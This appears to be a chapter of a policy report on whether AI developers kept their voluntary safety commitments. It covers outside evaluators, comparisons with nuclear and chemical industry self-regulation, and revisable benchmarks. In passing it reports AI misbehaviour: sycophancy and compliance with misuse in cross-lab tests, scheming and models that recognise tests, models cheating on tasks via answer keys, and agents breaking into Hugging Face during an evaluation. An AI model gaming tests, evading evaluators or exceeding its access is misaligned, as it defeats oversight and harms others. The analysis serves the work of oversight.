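The Seoul promise is easier to judge because it required a document by a set date. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of these documents. The table combines the early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* with METR's list from December 2025. Four companies joined after the summit, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added new names on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

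| Safety framework | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published by early 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft only) | Magic |
| Published by December 2025 | None | Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Not published by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

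So ten of the original sixteen had published a framework around the deadline, if xAI's draft counts. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that judged more strictly, found that ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil every part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. It gave six companies an F and no company higher than a B-minus.

The frameworks vary a lot in content. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed that December. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six of the twenty signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had all three. A framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily break the promise, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in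 other ways. Omitting conditions for halting development is harder to excuse, since the signatories expressly promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not control.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The criteria come from a scheme that borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, so the scores do not measure how much of their Seoul promises companies kept. The more relevant finding is that the frameworks' language is often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept its word. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause in development.

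The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is that year's closest thing to a compliance study. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Almost sixteen months after the deadline, the institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish a full safety framework. xAI had a framework by then, but the institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, which is a framework's main purpose. Four companies with frameworks had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

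The index's grades, from a C-plus for Anthropic to an F for Mistral, are a poor measure of compliance because the reviewers applied their own absolute standards. For example, one of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, something no company had committed to in Washington or Seoul.

Despite these gaps, the Seoul deadline probably changed what some companies did. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, apparently covered three frameworks, and its list had grown to eleven by early 2025. Some of those companies might have published a framework anyway, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence that so many did so within months of a public deadline. The White House record contains no comparable evidence that a promise made a difference.

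### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A promise to publish something is much weaker if it sets no date. In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document that reports a model's limits and safety tests. Google told critics that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April, but critics thought it left out too much. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises. Google maintained that it was keeping them.

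Google and its critics both had a case. In 2023 Google had promised the White House reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", and members of the public were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro. But that text sets no deadline for a report and does not define a public release. The Seoul text includes a commitment to public transparency, also without a deadline. Critics could reasonably say that a safety report is most useful before people start using a model, but neither text required one by then.

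### The case for voluntary promises

Several people told Transformer that the White House commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototype policies in action. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different ways of meeting a promise without thinking mainly about legal risk, and can follow a common practice across countries with very different legal systems. In Seoul, companies from China, the United Arab Emirates, Europe and the US accepted the same text, which no national legislature could have imposed.

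Safety frameworks are the best example. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. Twelve companies had frameworks by the end of 2025, and lawmakers in the EU and California had adopted parts of the idea. Companies were free to design their own frameworks, and they made different choices. xAI and Magic, for instance, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it thought they would suit a young science better.

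Good ideas have spread only partway. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them. Companies could copy much of this without new science. The gap should shrink over time if the cycle is working well, but a single set of scores cannot show whether it has.

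Many people who welcomed the promises did not think they would be enough. The White House itself called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Grant Fergusson of the digital policy group EPIC was harsher, telling Transformer that companies had the trappings of responsible development with little follow-through, and that outsiders did not know the results of the companies' red-teaming or even exactly what they were testing for.

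Fergusson's complaint also matters for the experimentalist argument, because nobody can learn from a company's experiment without seeing the results. Wang and colleagues want future promises to specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. A promise can do this and still leave the method open, so it need not conflict with the experimentalist advice to keep goals open. Wang and colleagues suggest, for example, that six months after signing, each company publish a report on what it did under each promise. Companies could still red-team however they liked, and reviewers could compare the reports. Anthropic already has a web page that lists what it has done under each of its promises, although the page is the company's own account.

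## Peer review and outside audit of developers

Anthropic's web page about its own promises may well be accurate, but readers have no way to tell. The experimentalist cycle relies on reviewers to check such claims. In the example of the hypothetical developers Alder, Birch and Cedar, Birch's staff reviewed Alder's puzzle test and caught its flaw.

Six things made that possible. Birch's staff had access to Alder's method as well as its score. They had a standard to judge the method against, the behavior of real attackers. They knew enough about hacking to spot the problem, and they were independent enough of Alder to mention it. The other members heard about the finding. Finally, Alder faced a licensing law if it ignored the review and the scheme collapsed.

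Without a standard, even a reviewer with full access can only offer an opinion, and the company can answer with the opinion of its own experts. If a bad review has no consequences, the company can ignore it. Publication matters less than whether the report reaches someone with power over the company, so a confidential report can work and a public one can fail.

### Companies testing each other's models

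In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's released models. They published the results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. The most laborious part used a version of Claude as an auditor. Starting from 250 prompts, it invented situations and played the user in long conversations with the model under test, to see whether the model would, for example, help with something harmful or encourage a delusion. Another Claude model scored the transcripts, which rarely revealed the name of the model under test.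 The misuse scores came from roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

None of the OpenAI or Anthropic models was badly misaligned, but all of them did something worrying in the simulations. OpenAI's o3 did about as well as Anthropic's best models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went along with misuse more readily, and every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models declined to answer factual questions much more often than OpenAI's models, which gave more wrong answers.

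The testers had much less access than an employee would. They used the public programming interface, with some outer safety filters relaxed, and Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not work well with it. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little, since they depend on what the auditor happened to probe. Having Claude grade Claude is also an obvious weakness, although the good result for o3 suggests that any bias was not large.

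Each company wrote its own report and showed the other its results before publication, to prevent misunderstandings. It is hard to find anything the exercise changed. The models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay a release. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but that model came out only about a month after testing ended, so most of the work on it was probably finished by then. Bowman and colleagues say that OpenAI's results taught them about Claude's limitations, which is useful but isn't yet a change in conduct.

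The closest successor to the two rivals' review of each other used an outside reviewer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. This is far better access than the rivals gave each other, presumably because METR doesn't sell models. But a company could drop out quietly, so the public can't be sure that only four started. METR also concedes that its relationships with the companies may have influenced its judgement calls.

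### Outside evaluators

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined several abilities, including offensive cybersecurity and working alone for long periods. The regular testers include METR and Apollo Research. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on companies for access to and free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past assessments, and those marked as having no company involvement concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR needs a company's invitation to assess a closed model properly, and a company can stop inviting an evaluator that embarrasses it.

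Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the embedded work it recommends. But the first reason is hard to dispute after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation.

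Even with better access, reviewers would still be relying on weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the settings testers tried. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as testers move from single models to groups of agents. A review that finds no problems may therefore be weak evidence of safety.

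METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are some of the best evidence that outside review can have an effect. In spring 2026, METR published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's section on automated research, meaning AI systems doing AI research (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines anticipated in the updated review. Such a revision would be more than the 2025 exchange can be shown to have produced, but it would change a document rather than a safeguard or release.

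The next round produced a disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could make this judgement because Anthropic had written down a threshold, which gave the reviewers a standard the company could hardly reject. Anthropic largely decides whether the finding has any consequences.

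### Government tests and public grades

AI safety institutes can test models before release at public expense, but they usually need the developer's cooperation. OpenAI said in its answers to a Future of Life Institute (2025) questionnaire that it had worked with the American and British institutes and with private evaluators, and that outside assessors of o3 had received early versions and the final candidates. It reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company some control over what the public learns.

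Government testing has clearly changed what developers do, at least on narrow problems. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI, the American institute, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Such flaws are easy to agree on and take little effort to fix. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would strain cooperation between the developer and the institute much more.

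Outside groups can publicly grade developers without their permission, and the companies can't suppress the grades. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and the scoring of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues rely largely on what companies publish, though the institute also uses companies' answers to its questionnaire. The institute is independent of the companies but not neutral, since it campaigns for stricter limits on AI. The main weakness of this kind of review is lack of access, because graders can read a company's framework but can't see whether the company follows it. They also can't make a company act on a bad grade.

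### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

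Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists financial independence as a requirement for evaluators. Accenture seems an odd choice by that standard, unless its business with Anthropic is too small to matter to such a large firm.

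METR was a stronger choice. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators. Those with the least access investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier, so Anthropic could in principle suppress its review. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. So far, only METR is in the top tier. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both developers wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and a source said Anthropic had since become more open.

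OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire makes tools for examining the inner workings of models. The table compares the terms of three arrangements.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
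|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, some of them unreleased, with training data and records of flagged behaviour | A handful of models, with selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
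| Company's control over publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Redactions of confidential information; Apollo can explain its limits publicly | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish findings.

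Critics said at once that this was not what Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI approves assessors' staff in many cases and can choose which employees the assessors talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

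OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. This is reasonable for a pilot, but it doesn't show that OpenAI kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, even though Transluce has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) fairly concluded that the partners are credible and the work is valuable, but that it falls short of the September pledge.

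Some of Transluce's terms are quite good. It takes no payment, and it will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings without redactions. Transluce will document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, but that standard covers how evaluators work and does not set how safe a model must be. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes to fill this gap by having evaluators test the developer's own safety claims. It also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. Transluce's published terms give it the right to report but not to delay a release.

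Interviews are also less useful if employees are afraid to talk. That autumn OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot determine who is right. But Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which evaluators would have to worry about even if OpenAI's account is correct.

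The fullest example of what deep access can produce is METR's study of Anthropic, which began before the pledges and was formally separate from them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. An outsider using only public documents could not have made that estimate with similar authority.

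METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

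He may be right, which is a serious problem for the experimentalist cycle because the most informative results are apparently the ones that would help competitors speed up. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. This is an improvement, but it is closer to an audit certificate than to peer review.

### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

Two older industries also set up programmes to police themselves after disasters, with very different results.

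In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities realized that another accident anywhere could close all their plants, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees named his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this idea.

INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years. A team of around twenty people, including experienced staff from other utilities, spends about two weeks there. They watch operators at work, examine maintenance and training, and compare what they see with INPO's written performance objectives. They then discuss their findings with the utility's managers and chief executive. INPO gives the plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5.

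INPO does not make these ratings public, but it presents them to the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to sit among peers whose business that plant endangers. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, reinforces both pressures with its power to shut a plant.

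Rees describes how these pressures combined at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO had criticized its management for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's leadership that its recovery plan was inadequate, and within months the chief executive and the president had both left. Peer review needed the regulator's order to become effective, but INPO could then address a problem in the company's leadership that the regulator found harder to reach.

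By the industry's own figures, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. It is unclear how much of this drop was due to INPO, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the commission tightened its own rules in the same period. Rees relied heavily on interviews and internal documents, which are good evidence of how the pressure worked but much weaker evidence of its effect. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, which both INPO and the regulator had missed for years.

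### Chemicals: promises without inspectors

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The Canadian chemical industry responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in the late 1980s. Members had to accept a set of principles and six codes of management practice on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. They assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. For more than a decade the American programme required no outside certification, and the association did not expel members for failing to comply.

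Unlike INPO, Responsible Care had many non-members in its industry, so researchers could compare them with members. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed roughly 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's releases, as reported in a federal register, by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of its size and type. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates showed them improving more slowly.

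King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing what it requires. Their evidence is limited because the plants reported their own emissions and the firms that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture. If non-members copied the codes, the comparison would also understate the programme's effect. King and Lenox measured only pollution and did not measure accidents, although the programme was started after one.

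Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later addressed some of these points. In one 2013 study, which tried to correct for firms' self-selection into the programme, members' plants had toxicity-weighted air pollution about 16 per cent higher than comparable plants outside it. In another, using data from the same period, membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. Both estimates depend on how well the statistics correct for self-selection. If both are right, a programme without inspectors did little to reduce pollution, which mostly harms other people, but helped prevent accidents, which also harm the company's own plant and workers. AI developers might similarly take more care to prevent failures that would hurt themselves.

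### Which of the two AI review resembles

AI developers now have better reviewers than Responsible Care had in its first decade. Much like an INPO team, METR's team at Anthropic knows the technology well and can examine conduct directly. AI reviewers also publish far more than INPO does.

For AI developers, the consequences of a bad review are much closer to those under Responsible Care than to those under INPO. INPO can tell a utility that its plant falls below a written standard that the whole industry accepts, while METR can at most tell Anthropic that it may have crossed a threshold that Anthropic wrote. Each AI developer also chooses its evaluators and negotiates their terms, whereas a utility cannot choose a more lenient inspector. This difference matters more than who pays. INPO is funded entirely by fees from the companies it inspects, but a single utility cannot stop paying without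 putting its insurance at risk, while Accenture works for one client that can decide not to renew its contract.

AI developers would find it hard to simply copy INPO. Most of the utilities that founded it were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they lost little by showing each other their methods. The US commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar body for offshore drilling but recognized that oil companies would worry about giving away proprietary information. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its redactions. AI developers also have less reason to feel like hostages of each other. The July breach, for example, did not shut down any of OpenAI's competitors.

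INPO's confidentiality suggests that an evaluator could protect trade secrets by giving its full report only to a few people who can act on it and publishing a shorter version for everyone else. Transluce's agreement does part of this by sending the unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's board committee, but that committee belongs to the organization under review. By contrast, INPO's ratings also go to rival chief executives and an insurer, and the regulator backing the system can close a plant without the owner's consent.

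## Revisable benchmarks and thresholds

Most AI developers set their own thresholds, and the tests behind them can go out of date within months. Experimentalists propose revisable benchmarks, but participants who can update a test can also weaken it, so it matters who makes the changes and why.

### From a test score to a safeguard

After a model is tested, someone at the developer has to decide whether the results mean that it has reached a capability threshold that requires safeguards.

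Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. It also promises to control which trusted users are exempt from the classifiers, reward outsiders who find jailbreaks, and protect the model against theft.

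This threshold does not specify a test score. If a model answers 80 per cent of the questions in a virology exam correctly, somebody still has to judge whether a novice with that model could grow a pathogen. Growing one also takes equipment and practice, and two honest experts could easily disagree about whether the novice could do it.

A developer could avoid this judgement by writing a number into its framework, as xAI and Magic largely do. Anthropic moved in the other direction in October 2024, according to the log of revisions since 2023 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them first. Staff instead had to argue in writing that a model was far enough below each threshold. A written argument can include evidence that a fixed number would miss, but outsiders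 find it harder to check, and a company eager to release a model may be too easily convinced.

### What rivals need from a shared test

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, want four qualities in tests of general-purpose AI:

1. Internal validity means that the result is true of the test itself and does not come from luck or the phrasing of the questions. One study they cite ran the same science exam ten times with the same kind of prompt and got noisy results.
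2. External validity means that the result tells people something about the world outside the test. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the model can cheaply remove its safeguards.
3. Reproducibility means that another team using the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results.
4. Portability means that other organizations can run the test on their own machines without much extra engineering. The British institute's Inspect software helps with this.

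Rival developers probably care most about reproducibility. If one developer reports that another's model is dangerous, the second will want to run the test itself before it delays a release. But to do that it needs the questions, and it could train its next model on them. Paskov and colleagues therefore want test data to be released securely, with assurance that developers have not used it to build their systems. The simplest arrangement is probably for a neutral body to hold the questions and run the test for everyone.

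### Why tests need revision

METR's time horizon is a widely cited measure of how much a model can do on its own. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Measuring it requires some tasks so long that the model usually fails them, and METR has been running out of these. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A framework with a 40-hour threshold could not be applied reliably until someone wrote longer tasks.

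In June 2026 METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. Longer tasks would not have solved this problem. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times, solving it honestly 40 times, failing 30 times, and passing 30 times by cheating, perhaps by finding the answer key. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent if the testers leave those attempts out. If the threshold is 50 per cent, whether the model crosses it depends on the scoring rule. It isn't obvious which rule is best, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but the cheating may itself be dangerous.

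Some benchmarks need revision because their tests are wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, with automatic tests that check each fix a model writes. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* covers an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so it is hard to know whether a given score is too high or too low. The 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the whole set, though the 362 that were not examined probably have a lower rate of faulty tests, since OpenAI picked the ones that models often failed.

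Even when a benchmark's questions are sound, the set-up can change the result. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that feeds a model its task and manages its memory. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that had memory features designed by OpenAI.

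The score from the standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score is usually the better guide to danger, because a capable attacker will use the best set-up available. Paskov and colleagues similarly recommend strong elicitation, in which testers try hard to bring out everything a model can do. If a rule had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, without specifying the harness, OpenAI could have chosen whether the rule applied to GPT-6 Astra.

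A standard has to specify the test protocol as well as the questions. The protocol should cover at least the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and how cheating is handled. For safety tests, it would make sense to require one score from a common set-up and another from the strongest set-up the testers can build.

### Many benchmarks, few of them maintained

Safety benchmarks need maintenance to replace leaked questions and correct wrong ones, but most do not seem to get it. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released since 2018, and classes the code repositories of 137 (70 per cent) and the datasets of 96 as stale. A few of these benchmarks may need no upkeep, but the SWE-bench audit suggests that this is risky to assume. Only 7 of the 195 are in the catalogue's "Popular" tier, so there is little agreement on which ones to use.

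The same label can also mean different things. Solanke found three benchmarks that report a "safety score". One measures whether a model avoids leaking forbidden information, another measures safety tailored to individual users, and the third is a weighted measure of medical safety. A code that required "a safety score of 90 per cent" would therefore specify almost nothing. Refusal rates are even more confusing, because a high rate is good on a test of harmful requests and bad on a test of harmless ones. Solanke has not counted these inconsistencies across the whole catalogue, so it is unclear how common they are. The proposed remedy, which would take fairly little effort, is to publish every benchmark with exact definitions of its measures, including who or what judges the answers.

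Some newer benchmarks are harder to game. A model could score perfectly on keeping secrets by refusing every question, so NESSiE has a combined measure that also requires the model to give information to people entitled to it. PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can improve other models, checks for cheating because agents have trained on the test data or downloaded models that others had already tuned.

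### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Developers also revise their thresholds and safeguards on their own. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety official propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log what changed, but competitors, governments and outside reviewers have no vote.

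Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 said it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

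Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The two lists can differ greatly. For AI that could dramatically speed up research, Anthropic thinks every developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not gain much by stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects and log all critical development work.

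Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay a highly capable model are in an appendix. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and will stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither promise covers the most worrying situation, in which several companies are roughly level and some are careless. An April 2026 revision added that Anthropic might also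 pause in other circumstances, but only as a statement of intent.

Version 3.0 also added a duty for Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The company must get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. It must also keep a public list of safety goals. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its reward programme. By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

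Critics mostly objected to Anthropic withdrawing its promise to pause. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others did, it could have said so from the start. Anthropic can fairly reply that it always called the policy a living document, but others can't rely on a promise to pause if the company can withdraw it before it has to pause.

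### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about competitors

Other developers' frameworks already included provisions about competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve.

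The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends its safeguards to the whole industry. It says that Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt something similar, because safeguards at one company do little for society if the others have none.

OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check because it requires a specific event and a public announcement. An outsider would find it hard to tell when Google had used its clause. Anthropic announced its change but acted on a prediction about its rivals, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released something.

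### Learning or loosening

Relaxing a rule does not always make it worse. The parties to the Montreal Protocol relaxed some of their targets, and the protocol still worked. One way to judge a revision is to ask whether it rests on new evidence about risk or only on news about competitors. A company that finds a capability is less dangerous than it thought, or that a safeguard doesn't work, has learned something about risk, whether the rule then becomes weaker or stricter. If the rule becomes weaker and the only new information is about competitors, the company has loosened it without learning anything about the risk.

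The table applies this test to some of the changes in Anthropic's log.

| Date | Change | Reason Anthropic gave | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Up to six months between full evaluations, instead of three | Frequent rounds left too little time to improve the tests | Learning |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks are a likelier route to misuse | Unclear: an argument about risk, without new evidence |
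| February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | Less careful competitors might set the pace | Loosening |
| May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons | Closer match to the threat | Unclear: no new evidence in the log |
| July 2026 | New wording for the threshold on automated AI research | Problems with the definition | Unclear: no new evidence in the log |

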